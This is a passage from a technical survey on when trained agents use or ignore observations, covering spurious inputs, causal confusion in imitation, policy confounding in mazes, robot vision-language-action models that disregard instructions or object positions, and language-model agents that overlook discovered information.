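An optimal agent has w = 1 and ignores the light. For any other w, the light's error adds 0.01 × (1 − w)² to the variance of X, which reduces the reward over an episode by 0.2 × (1 − w)². An agent that relies equally on the door and the light loses only 0.05 out of a total of nearly 20. But if someone reverses the light, the two halves of that agent's action cancel out, apart from noise, and it no longer controls the door.

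The best policy here is unique, so this is a near-tie rather than a tie. The light and the door differ by an error with variance 0.01, and training can distinguish them only through that error. In the earlier linear model, an unneeded input with the same variance kept about a third of its weight after 1,000 steps. Longer training or a less accurate light should therefore reduce the agent's reliance on the light.

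Caron and colleagues' own method first estimates which variables affect which, then trains the policy on experience simulated from that causal model. Its average reward was 19.06 under training conditions and 19.05 with the light fixed. The SAC agent therefore scored at least 0.45 below what a policy could attain, so it could rely on the light and still score well, but not optimally.

### Thousands of noise inputs

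The light carries real information about the door, so a policy might learn to use it. Grooten, Sokar and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Noise Filtering with Dynamic Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead added inputs of random noise. They trained policies to move four simulated bodies, with noise as up to 99% of the inputs. They ran every setting with five random seeds and trained for a million steps in the main experiments.

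Humanoid, the most complex body, normally has 376 inputs. Adding 3,384 noise inputs brings the total to 3,760, 90% of them noise. With that much noise, a standard algorithm called TD3 reached an average return of only 817, while Grooten and colleagues' version of TD3 reached 4,968, about as good as the standard algorithms did without noise. On HalfCheetah, a simpler body with 17 real inputs, TD3 reached 9,453 and their version reached 11,086 at the same proportion of noise.

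The method keeps only a fifth of the connections from the inputs to the first layer of the network. Every 1,000 steps it removes the weakest 5% of these and adds the same number at random. In HalfCheetah, connections gradually moved from the noise inputs to the real ones, but some to noise remained. On Humanoid, even a network with a fixed random fifth of the connections did better than the full network, so part of the benefit came from having fewer connections to noise.

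Noise has no value of information, so the poor return of standard TD3 reflects the difficulty of learning. The return doesn't show how much the policy relied on the noise, since a policy that ignored the noise but never learned to use the real inputs could also score badly. To measure reliance, one would hold the real inputs fixed, draw new noise and see whether the policy's actions change.

Such a test would have to change the noise inputs together. Suppose each of the 3,384 inputs has a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 0.01 in a linear policy. One input shifts the action by about 0.01, but together they shift it by about 0.01 × √3,384 ≈ 0.58. An engineer who changed them one at a time might conclude that the policy ignores all of them.

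Louder noise also lowered returns. In the linear model, training removes the weight on an independent input faster if the input varies more. But the network starts with weights of similar size on every input, so louder noise disrupts the agent's early behaviour more, and in reinforcement learning that behaviour produces the training data. At 16 times the original noise level, the sparse version of SAC did almost as well on HalfCheetah as standard SAC did at the original level.

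Removing every connection to an unneeded input could be a disadvantage if the task changes. In longer runs of four million steps, Grooten and colleagues shuffled all the inputs every million steps without telling the agent, so some former noise inputs began to carry information. Their method recovered faster than the standard algorithms. They suggest that the few connections it had left on noise inputs helped it adapt sooner.

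### Timers and backgrounds in games

Many inputs that look irrelevant to a person carry information in the levels used for training. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, describe agents that played 47 levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog* with a reward for moving forward. Saliency maps highlighted the timer, the scoreboard, and background objects such as clouds.

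An agent that saw only the scoreboard could reach the training target of 5,000 points. When Song and colleagues covered the scoreboard and retrained two types of network, the average reward on 11 new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one and from 1,130 to 1,250 for the other. The standard deviation between training runs was 40.

A designer might draw the scoreboard with no path to future rewards except through the player's score so far. But Sonic's screen shows only part of a level, and the agent plays the same 47 levels repeatedly. If it moves through a level in much the same way each time, the timer indicates where it is and what lies beyond the edge of the screen. Clouds can help identify the level. The graph for the training data therefore contains a path like

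timer ← elapsed time → position → obstacles ahead → reward.

The timer is requisite because the agent cannot observe obstacles beyond the screen, and the visible image may not reveal the exact position. The correlation between the timer and what comes next exists only because the agent follows a particular policy, which researchers call *policy confounding*. On a new level, or if the agent is delayed, the timer no longer predicts what comes next.

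The experiment with only the scoreboard shows that the scoreboard is useful on its own, but not that it adds anything to the rest of the image. Agents could also reach the training target without the scoreboard, so its value when the rest of the image is available may be small or zero.

Song and colleagues built a simpler problem in which the agent always sees the whole state, in two encodings. One has 100 numbers and is the same in every level, and the other has 1,000 numbers and changes from level to level, like a background. Either encoding is enough to choose the best action.

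Whether the background is requisite now depends on how the analyst draws the graph. If the graph treats the first encoding as the state, that encoding blocks every path from the background to future costs, so the background is nonrequisite. If the graph treats both encodings as displays of a hidden state, both are requisite, even though neither adds value once the other is observed. The two graphs describe the same problem, but only the first shows that the shared encoding reveals the state exactly.

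With one training level, infinitely many mixtures of the two encodings are optimal. Song and colleagues prove that, in a one-step linear problem, gradient descent leaves some weight on the background, so the policy must do worse on new levels.

A small calculation shows how the number of levels matters. Suppose the correct action equals a number x, which one input shows in every level. Each of the n training levels also has its own background input, which shows x in that level and 0 in the others. In level i, the action is

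(w + bᵢ)x,

where w is the weight on the shared input and bᵢ the weight on that level's background. If all the weights start at 0, w grows n times as fast as each bᵢ, because every level contributes to it. Training stops when w + bᵢ = 1, so w = n/(n + 1) and bᵢ = 1/(n + 1). The background's share is one half with one level, 9% with ten levels and 2% with 47. More levels reduce the reliance but never completely remove it.

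The network's design also affects how training breaks such ties. In Song and colleagues' linear problem, adding layers reduced the loss on new levels, even though the extra layers didn't let the policy represent anything new. When they showed convolutional networks only the backgrounds, one design could memorise 30 levels, but a larger one couldn't use the backgrounds to memorise even two.

They also trained 16 architectures on 100 levels of CoinRun, a platform game. All scored between 9 and 10 on the training levels, but only 2.5 to 6.5 on new ones. CoinRun's levels differ in layout as well as appearance, so this gap does not measure reliance on backgrounds.

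### Imitating an expert

In *behavioural cloning*, a system learns from recordings of an expert to predict what the expert did in each situation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A system that sees the light may learn to brake only when the light is on. It matches the recordings well but fails on the road, because the light can't come on until the system brakes.

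Suppose a typical stretch of driving has 180 steps without braking, then 20 with braking. A policy that repeats the previous action, as shown by the brake light, is wrong only when the expert starts or stops braking. That is 2 steps in 200, so it agrees with the expert 99% of the time. But if the light is off when the policy starts driving, it never brakes.

The utility in this graph is agreement with the expert, so the light is useful if it helps predict the expert's next action. Whether it can do so depends on what else the imitator sees. Suppose the driver has noticed a pedestrian who is hidden from the imitator's camera. The path

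light ← previous action ← pedestrian → next action

is then open, and the light is requisite. But if the imitator observes everything that influences the driver's next action, these observations block every path from the light, so it is nonrequisite.

De Haan and colleagues trained imitators on five control tasks and games, with and without information about the expert's previous action. The experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning. In MountainCar, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, the imitator observed both state variables that caused the expert's actions, so the previous action was nonrequisite. Imitators that received it still needed more demonstrations to earn the same reward in MountainCar, and in some of the other tasks they never caught up.

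The previous action alone gave 0.654 bits of information about the expert's next action, compared with 0.377 and 0.707 bits for the two state variables, so an imitator could easily use it as a substitute for the real causes. In MountainCar, an exactly optimal imitator would ignore the previous action wherever the expert has one definite action for each state. But copying the previous action gives a different result from using the state only when the expert changes its action, and these moments may be a small part of the data.

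The same demonstrations could also produce better policies. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to imitate the expert with random subsets of its inputs hidden, then ran the policies to see which subset earned the most reward. In MountainCar and the walking task Hopper, this procedure found the right inputs within tens of episodes and gave results close to those of imitators that never received the previous action.

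De Haan and colleagues also discuss an experiment in which Dequan Wang and colleagues trained imitators to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Some of the imitators saw the car's past positions as well as the current scene.

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out expert data (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
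| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The imitators with history predicted the expert better but drove worse. Past positions reveal the car's speed and may reflect the driver's intentions, and a single image shows neither. The history is plausibly requisite for predicting the expert, so the network's use of it is consistent with the graph. But agreeing with the expert in recorded situations does not ensure good driving in situations that the imitator creates itself.

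Changing the objective can remove this problem. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the policy acts in the environment during training and is trained to make its behaviour over whole episodes resemble the expert's. A policy that brakes only when the brake light is already on never starts braking, so training penalises it. De Haan and colleagues found that GAIL's results on Hopper did not differ significantly whether or not the policy observed the previous action. But GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes on Hopper and did no better than chance on the Atari games.

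An imitator may need its history to infer a hidden state, even though the history also reveals the previous action. Deleting the history would remove both kinds of information. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) presents a later method for this case, which does not let the imitator act during training. The method relies on knowing that the previous action is the misleading variable.

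In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) instead change the system's starting state to find out which variables to hide. They prove that under certain assumptions their method never hides a variable that influences the expert. *GABRIL* (2025) uses data on where people look to guide the imitator's attention. All of these methods supply information that the recorded observations and actions don't contain, which is necessary when several policies fit the recordings almost equally well.

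### Backgrounds that are easy to predict

Some agents learn a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen next, and choose their actions using the network's internal summary of the situation. Hutson, Kauvar and Haber (2024), in *Policy-shaped prediction*, tested whether useless but predictable details could disrupt such agents. They placed two simulated bodies against a background of coloured squares. The squares depended only on the elapsed time and the agent's previous action, and had no effect on reward.

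The table gives the average return on the task Cheetah Run, with three training runs for each result.

| Method | Plain background | Predictable background | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, with a world model | 521 | 158 | 70% |
| DreamerPro, with a world model | 908 | 40 | 96% |
| DrQv2, without a world model | 736 | 565 | 23% |
| Policy-shaped prediction | 712 | 383 | 46% |

DreamerV3 trains its world model to reconstruct the image and predict the reward, so the graph needs a utility node for image prediction. The current background indicates the elapsed time, which helps to predict the next background. The background can therefore be requisite for image prediction even though it is useless for running. Hutson and colleagues found that DreamerV3 reproduced the background very accurately but blurred the cheetah or replaced it with background.

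This explains the low return even if the policy ignores the coloured squares. The world model has limited capacity, and every error in the background adds to its loss. If it uses too much capacity on the background, it poorly represents the information the policy needs about the cheetah's body.

Hutson and colleagues' method changes the objective by giving more weight in the reconstruction loss to objects that influence the policy's action more. It measures influence as the action's sensitivity to each pixel, averaged over each object in the image. A tenth of the weight remains uniform, because an untrained policy's sensitivities don't reliably show what matters. The method also discourages the image encoder from storing the previous action, which the model already receives separately.

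Grouping pixels into objects makes a large difference. With weights from individual pixels and no penalty for storing the previous action, the return was 379 with the predictable background and 418 with the plain one. The full method reached 383 and 712, respectively. This supports the explanation based on the objective, although the full method still lost nearly half its return when the predictable background replaced the plain one.

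DrQv2 trains its image encoder as part of the policy and has no separate image-prediction objective, which is consistent with its smaller drop in return on Cheetah Run. On Hopper Stand, a harder task, average return fell from 753 to 210 for DrQv2, from 867 to 5 for DreamerV3, and from 866 to 129 for policy-shaped prediction, which learned a successful policy in only one of its three runs. These drops show that the background made learning harder, but they don't measure how much the trained policies relied on it.

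### Redrawing the graph without explaining everything

In the door experiment, the prediction fails for the light however carefully one draws the graph, because the researchers specified the reward and the training data themselves and no path makes the light requisite. The previous action in MountainCar is a similar case if the expert acted only on variables the imitator could see. The graph is also clear for the noise inputs, but evidence that the policy relies on them is missing.

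The Sonic timer, the driving history and the predictable background can each help with the objective used in training, so calling them irrelevant confuses that objective with what the designer wanted. With the second encoding in Song and colleagues' fully visible problem, more than one policy is optimal, and the graph doesn't predict which one training will produce.

To test the prediction fairly, an analyst must draw the graph from the training data and objective before measuring what the policy uses. Otherwise, the analyst could explain away any failed prediction by adding an arrow to the graph. The graph should include any selection of the data, the limited number of levels, the variables that the agent can't see and every term in the loss.

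One can also check the consequences of an added arrow without examining the original policy. If the driving history helps to predict the expert, a model that receives it should predict new expert data better, and it did. For the Sonic timer, the corresponding test would compare the highest training reward attainable with and without the timer while the rest of the image stays visible. If the timer did not raise that reward, the new arrow would still be possible, but it would no longer explain why training favoured the timer.

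Comparing policies trained with and without an input can mislead when the input mainly makes learning easier. In Pong, an imitator that saw the expert's previous action predicted new expert data better than one that didn't. The expert's choices may have depended on something hidden from the imitator, or the previous action may have been easier to learn from than the positions of the ball and paddles. If the advantage disappeared with more data and longer training, the second explanation would be more likely.

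The redrawn graph also predicts which changes to training should reduce reliance on the unneeded observation. Starting the Sonic timer at a random value would break its connection with position, so an agent trained that way should rely on it less. Similarly, an imitator that can see the road should rely less on the dashboard light if the light fails at random in the recordings. If reliance stayed the same after long training with such a change, the added arrow would not be enough to explain it.

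The same reasoning applies to robots and language-model agents built by fine-tuning a large pretrained model. If a kind of object or irrelevant text never appears in the fine-tuning data, fine-tuning does not directly train the model to change its existing response to it. A graph of the new task alone would then be a poor guide to whether the model uses it, because the response may come from the earlier training.

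## Evidence on required observations that policies ignore

A policy can also score well in training while ignoring an observation that the graph marks as requisite, then fail when something pushes it off its usual course. The clearest examples come from small mazes, where researchers can check every step. Evidence from robots and language-model agents is larger in scale but harder to interpret.

### A colour that the agent can read off its location

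Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, trained agents in a maze called the Frozen T-Maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must then walk to the far end, where there is a green goal and a purple goal. It gets a reward of 1 at the goal that matches the signal, loses 1 at the other, and loses 0.1 for every step. It sees its location at every step but the signal only at the start, so its input also includes its past observations.

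The agent can forget the signal before it chooses a goal, without losing any reward, if it always takes the upper path after green and the lower path after purple. Once it is on a path, its location shows which colour it saw.

Suau and colleagues trained agents in this maze and tested them in a version with a patch of ice in the middle. The ice makes an agent on the upper path slip to the lower one, and vice versa. Agents could already move between the paths in the original maze, so the ice doesn't take them anywhere new. Agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to reach the correct goal in the original maze but could no longer choose it after slipping.

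### Why forgetting the colour costs nothing

Suau and colleagues don't draw an influence diagram of the maze, so this analysis is not theirs. The hidden goal colour determines both the signal and which goal is rewarded, which gives the path signal ← goal colour → reward. None of the agent's later observations blocks this path, so the signal is requisite for every move. The signal is also valuable to the moves taken together, because an agent that never sees it picks the right goal half the time and averages a reward of 0 at the goal instead of 1.

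The signal has no value for the later moves alone. If a designer deletes it from the agent's memory but leaves it visible at the first move, the agent can still record the colour by going up after green and down after purple, as in the forgotten-bit problem. This loses no reward because the two paths are equally long. In a maze with a single corridor, the agent could record the colour only by wasting a step after one of the colours, such as purple. That would reduce its reward by 0.1 in half of all episodes, so remembering the signal would be worth 0.05.

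On its usual route, the agent can read the colour from the signal, its first location or its current location. All three give the same information, so a policy that reads only the current location is optimal during training. When the ice breaks the link between current location and colour, the agent goes to the wrong goal even though the correct colour is still in its input.

A policy that remembers the signal is also optimal. The zero value therefore means that training could produce a policy that ignores the signal at later moves, not that it will. By the shortfall argument, a high score proves that the agent uses the signal at some move, but doesn't show which one.

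### Policy confounding

Suau and colleagues explain the failure in terms of *state representations*, which are subsets of the agent's observation variables. A state representation is *Markov* if its variables are enough to predict the next reward and their own next values, for any action in any state. In the maze, the initial signal and the current location form a Markov representation.

A representation is *π-Markov* if it meets this standard for the states an agent visits under a policy π and the actions π takes there, even if it fails elsewhere. For the policy with a separate path for each colour, location alone is π-Markov after the first move.

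A policy π confounds a representation Φ if, for some state s and action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

or if the same kind of inequality holds for the probabilities of what comes next. The left side is the reward when the agent arrives by following π. On the right, "do" means that someone sets the variables in Φ to these values and considers every state that has them, including states that π never visits. An agent that follows the two-path policy reaches the green goal only after a green signal, so the left side is +1. If someone simply places an agent at the green goal, the signal could have been either colour, so the reward could be +1 or −1.

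Suau and colleagues prove that a π-Markov representation is always confounded if it drops variables that a minimal Markov representation needs. The representation can omit these variables only because of a correlation that the policy itself creates.

A variable can be necessary in this sense and still have no value of information. A Markov representation has to predict the results of both good and bad actions, even in places the agent would never choose to go. Value of information depends only on the best attainable return, so the signal can have no value for the later moves.

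Policy confounding can also make a policy use irrelevant information. Suau and colleagues give an example inspired by the Sonic timer, in which an agent that always takes the same route across a grid can choose its moves from the time alone. It then doesn't need to know its location, even though location determines the reward.

### Three mazes and two algorithms

PPO learns only from experience collected with its current policy, or one very close to it. DQN, another standard algorithm, stores experience in a replay buffer and learns from samples of it, including experience collected under older policies. Suau and colleagues compared the two algorithms in the Frozen T-Maze and two other small mazes, with ten random seeds each.

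In **Key2Door**, the agent must collect a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. It sees only its location, so it has to use its past locations to work out whether it has the key. During training it always starts near the key, so it always has the key by the time it gets close to the door. In the test, it starts close to the door without the key.

In Diversion, the agent sees its row and column, which together make up the whole state. The best route stays in the top row, so the agent can learn to ignore the row. In the test version, a diversion sign forces the agent into the bottom row. This example shows that policy confounding can make an agent ignore part of what it currently sees, so it is not only a problem of memory.

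In all three mazes, PPO's test return rose at first and then fell as the agent committed to one route. DQN performed optimally in both versions of each maze long after its policy had converged. Both algorithms reached good policies in the training mazes, so this difference did not show in their training returns.

DQN's advantage depended on the size of its buffer. It kept its test performance in the Frozen T-Maze when the buffer held the last 100,000 experiences, but its performance declined when the buffer held only the last 10,000. A small buffer soon contains only experience from recent, very similar policies.

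Suau and colleagues also tried adding randomness. DQN normally stopped exploring after 20,000 steps. When it kept taking random actions 10% of the time, it did well in the icy maze even with the small buffer. For PPO, they replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one 20% of the time, and its test performance no longer fell.

DQN's exploration adds unusual routes to the training data but leaves the task unchanged, so remembering the signal still has no value for an optimal policy's later moves. Replacing PPO's actions changes the task because the first move can now go the wrong way. That move no longer reliably indicates the colour, so remembering the signal becomes valuable.

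Extra randomness also helped in Diversion but not in Key2Door, where even an agent that makes frequent mistakes rarely reaches the door without the key.

To check that PPO had stopped using the signal, Suau and colleagues switched it from green to purple in the agent's stored observations and left everything else unchanged. They measured the KL divergence between the policy's action probabilities before and after the switch. At the start of training, the signal had almost no effect anywhere. After 10,000 steps, it had a strong effect near the end of the upper path. By 100,000 steps, that effect had disappeared, while the effect at the starting cell had grown. The agent had therefore learned to use the signal at the later choice and then stopped.

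Suau and colleagues describe the mazes as teaching examples and leave open how much policy confounding occurs in more realistic settings. They also say they have no complete solution.

### Training on advantages

PPO can avoid the problem if the right quantity determines how strongly each sampled action changes the policy. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) compares two candidates, the Q-value and the advantage. An action's *Q-value* is the expected return from taking it and then following the current policy. Its *advantage* is the Q-value minus the state's average value under that policy.

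Suau illustrates the difference with a version of Key2Door in which the agent can see whether it has the key. The locations run from 0 to 6, and training episodes start at location 2. The agent gets a reward of 1 for opening the door with the key and 0 for reaching the door without it, and each step subtracts 0.01. At location 6, next to the door, the agent should go right if it has the key and left if it doesn't.

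Suppose the agent's representation contains only its location. The table shows what happens at location 6 as the policy improves.

| Chance of taking the best action | Chance of having the key | Advantage of going right with the key | Advantage of going right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.6 | 0.931 | 0.118 | −0.882 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.8 | 0.997 | 0.015 | −0.985 |
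| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

In every row, going right has a Q-value of 1 with the key and 0 without it. Training on Q-values therefore gives the agent a full-strength push towards going right whenever it does so with the key, but no push away when it does so without the key. In the last row, the agent goes right with the key in about 900 of every 1,000 visits to location 6, and these visits have a combined weight of about 900 with Q-values but about 5 with advantages. Going right without the key is a rare mistake, but with advantages it has a weight of nearly −1, so each mistake counts far more than a single success.

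Suau proves a general formula for this effect:

advantage of (s, a) = [1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))] × [Q(s, a) − average Q of the alternatives].

The alternatives are all other state-action pairs whose states look the same under the representation. In the first row, an agent at location 6 has the key and goes right with probability 0.832 × 0.5 = 0.416. The alternatives have an average Q-value of about 0.477, so the advantage is (1 − 0.416) × (1 − 0.477) ≈ 0.305. The more often a pair occurs, the smaller the first factor.

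Subtracting the average value doesn't change the exact gradient of the expected return. The subtraction still matters because training estimates the gradient from small batches, in which every visit to location 6 may be one with the key.

In all three mazes, PPO agents trained on advantages did well in both the training and test versions, while those trained on Q-values did badly in the test versions. REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, gave similar results.

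This seems to conflict with the earlier experiments, in which PPO used advantages and still failed. Suau attributes this to most versions of PPO normalising the advantages in each batch, which removes the scaling. If nearly every sample in a batch has a tiny advantage, normalising makes those advantages large again. In Key2Door, PPO did badly in the test with normalisation and well without it. Larger batches also helped agents trained on Q-values in Key2Door and Diversion, but made little difference in the Frozen T-Maze.

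Suau repeated the signal-flipping test in the Frozen T-Maze, averaging over 100 episodes. After 100,000 training steps, the agent trained on Q-values largely ignored the signal except at the start, while the agent trained on advantages used it throughout the maze.

The agent trained on Q-values always took one path for green and the other for purple, while the agent trained on advantages kept varying its route. The second agent's location was therefore a poorer guide to the colour, which gave it a reason to keep using the signal. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the direct effect of giving rare cases more weight.

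Suau draws no conclusions about more complex tasks because the mazes were designed to expose policy confounding. The proof covers discrete states and actions, and assumes that the Q-values come at least partly from actual returns, not just from a network that may itself ignore the key. Even under these conditions, training on advantages doesn't guarantee that a policy will use the right variables.

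### Robots that ignore their instructions

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a robot policy that receives camera images and a written instruction. Developers usually build one by fine-tuning a pretrained model on demonstrations. Many test their models on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket.

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced an instruction to pick up a bottle of salad dressing with meaningless text such as "xxx". The robot still picked up the bottle, with almost the same movements. When they removed the bottle, the robot reached for the place where it usually stood.

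*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. Rewording the instruction reduced success by an average of 25 percentage points, the second-smallest drop. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the Object suite of tasks. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero because the models tended to carry out the original task. Fei and colleagues concluded that the models tend to ignore language completely.

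That conclusion is too broad, because the instruction is worth much more in some suites than in others. In the Object suite, each task has its own arrangement of objects, so the scene shows which task it is. In the Goal suite, ten tasks share one scene. Both suites have the same graph, with the path instruction ← task → success, so the instruction is requisite in both. A policy without instructions could complete every task in the Object suite but only about one in ten in the Goal suite. The instruction is therefore worth about 0 in the Object suite and about 0.9 in the Goal suite.

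In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) measured success with the correct instruction and with an empty one. The tasks in a third suite, Spatial, share a goal and differ only in where the objects start.

| Model | Object: correct / empty | Goal: correct / empty | Spatial: correct / empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% / 96% | 98% / 12% | 92% / 58% |
| X-VLA | 100% / 60% | 94% / 10% | 98% / 48% |
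| GR00T N1.5 | 93% / 70% | 97% / 0% | – |
| π0.5 | 91% / 32% | 93% / 6% | 91% / 55% |
| SmolVLA | 89% / 0% | – | – |

All four models tested on the Goal suite failed most of the time without an instruction, as the instruction's high value of information predicts. But Fei and colleagues reported a significant loss from blank instructions only on a suite of long tasks. That is hard to reconcile with OpenVLA-OFT's drop from 98% to 12%.

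In the Object suite, where the instruction has no value, OpenVLA-OFT hardly needed it, while SmolVLA never succeeded without it. Either outcome is consistent with the graph and the value of information, because the scene and the instruction carry the same information and a policy could use either.

A linear classifier could identify the type of instruction from the later layers of every model with over 99% accuracy, so the information was present even in OpenVLA-OFT, which barely used it in the Object suite. Models that used the instruction also didn't always follow it. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it completed the task in 29 of 30 attempts.

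### Swapped instructions and a painted square

A model may fail on an empty instruction simply because the input is unfamiliar. A better test gives the model a familiar instruction that conflicts with the scene. Xie and Alanwar (2026) did this in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* by replacing the instruction with one for another task that was possible in the same scene.

| Model and suite | Completed the instructed task | Completed the scene's usual task |
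|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, Object | 0–1% | 97–100% |
| π0.5, Object | 28% | 30% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 97% | – |
| π0.5, Goal | 97% | – |

OpenVLA-OFT thus follows instructions almost perfectly when only the instruction identifies the task, and ignores them when the scene is enough to identify it. A single policy trained on all the suites showed the same difference, following 98% of swapped instructions in the Goal suite and none in the Object suite, so training separate policies does not explain it. When given meaningless text in the Goal suite, OpenVLA-OFT usually performed a single default task, such as turning on the stove, and succeeded only when that was the correct task.

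π0.5 kept using the instruction in the Object suite even though it was redundant in training. When the instruction and the scene conflicted, it completed neither task in 42% of attempts. Partial reliance on both sources can therefore be worse than full reliance on either.

Xie and Alanwar then tried to make a model ignore instructions in the Goal suite. They painted a coloured square in the corner of every training image, with a different colour for each of the ten tasks, and fine-tuned OpenVLA on these images. The square made the instruction redundant, so the instruction's value of information fell to zero. The model still followed 92% of swapped instructions, compared with 93% for a model trained without squares. When the instruction was unreadable, it completed the task shown by the square only 7–8% of the time.

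Their explanation is that the pretrained model could already use instructions, so it fitted the demonstrations without needing to learn what the square meant. In the Object suite, the layout had the advantage because the pretrained vision system already represented it. Neither the graph nor the value of information can show which of two redundant inputs has this advantage, because both are the same for either input.

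In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained with instructions succeeded 47.8% of the time, averaged over 24 household tasks, and one trained without them succeeded 44.6% of the time. The small gap suggests that the instruction adds little in these tasks, where the training and test scenes are very similar. It doesn't show whether the model trained with instructions relies on them.

### Remembered places

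Some models that respond to the instruction ignore a different requisite observation, the object's position. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six VLAs on tasks from the Object suite and recorded where the gripper first closed. They either swapped the requested object with another, or left the scene unchanged and requested a different object.

OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA went to the location of the scene's original task, whatever the instruction. Yet SmolVLA failed completely when Grant and colleagues tested it with empty instructions. The two teams may have used different versions of the model, or a model could need some familiar instruction to act and still ignore which object the instruction names.

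When the requested object was moved from its training position, the three models in the π family usually responded to the instruction but went to where the object had been during training. In training, an object's name was enough to predict roughly where it would be, so looking for it added little information. π0.5 reached the moved object in only 42 of 200 attempts, and other models almost never did.

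Zhang and colleagues examined π0.5's internal processing to see whether it could still locate the object. When the model processed the words that name the object, its attention to the image followed the object to its new position. They then blocked two routes by which the instruction can influence the action. One goes through the image, where the model can match the name to what the image shows, and the other goes directly from the words to the action.

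| Change to π0.5 | Reached the moved object, out of 200 attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| Route through the image blocked | 0 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 |

These counts exclude cases in which the object's new position was also the usual position of another object, so the first figure is 29 rather than 42. The model was using its observations, but the direct route often overrode them. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the robot reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts. Both routes led to the same place during training, so success in the original scenes could not reveal the conflict between them.

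Zhang and colleagues used this finding to improve the model without retraining it. When they strengthened the route through the image and suppressed the direct route, the success rate with moved objects rose from 16.6% to 40.8%.

Other results are more favourable to the models. After Grant and colleagues trained π0.5 on a physical robot arm, they moved an object 10–15 centimetres from its recorded position, and the unaltered policy went to the new position. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) finds that π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 react strongly to empty instructions and especially to words about direction. They react much less to rewording, which is usually correct because the task is the same.

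For the same reason, good results with reworded instructions don't prove that a model uses language. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 91.2% success under the language changes in LIBERO-Plus. A model that ignored instructions could also do well on those tests wherever the scene reveals the task.

### Language-model agents that don't use what they find

Language-model agents work in steps, such as running commands or reading documents, and each result becomes part of their input. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete task solutions in agents' environments to test whether the agents would use a solution they discovered.

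On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the agents found the solutions in 79–81% of runs but used them in only 37–50% of cases. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, over 90% of attempts included documentation for a command that "returns the complete solution to this task", but the agents used the command in fewer than 7% of attempts.

A solution is requisite in a graph of these tasks, but its value depends on how well an agent could do without it. If the best possible agent could solve a task unaided, the solution would not raise the highest achievable success rate, even if it would help a weaker agent. The agents may also have had reasons not to use the solution. For example, an agent trained not to cheat might avoid a command that reveals the answer. Engländer and colleagues attribute the result to a lack of curiosity about unexpected information. One could separate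 these explanations by giving agents equally unexpected information that is clearly legitimate to use.

*ACCORD* (2026) describes agents that take actions contradicting information they have already received. This is more likely when the information appeared many steps earlier, is buried in a long response, or is in a different format from the one the action requires. The information is still in the agent's input, so an influence diagram would have an arrow from it to the decision, but the arrow would not show how hard the information is for the model to find.

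Keeping more information in view may even have unwanted effects. Most agent systems copy a failed command word for word into the agent's record, followed by the error message. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines why small language models still repeat commands that have just failed. It acknowledges that the usual assumption that a model will read the error and avoid the mistake is well supported for more capable models.

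An agent can make a bad choice because it doesn't know the situation or because it doesn't act on what it knows. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) proposes a way to measure these two causes separately. The method uses a classifier on the model's internal activity to estimate the agent's beliefs, and infers from the agent's choices how much it values each outcome.

Suppose an agent believes with probability 0.8 that a key is on the left, and finding the key is worth 1. Going left has an expected value of 0.8 and going right 0.2, while an agent that knew where the key was would always get 1. If the agent goes right, its expected loss compared with full knowledge is 0.8. Of this, 0.6 comes from acting against its own belief, and the remaining 0.2 is the most that an agent already acting on its beliefs could gain from more information. This split is only as reliable as the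 classifier's estimate of the agent's beliefs.
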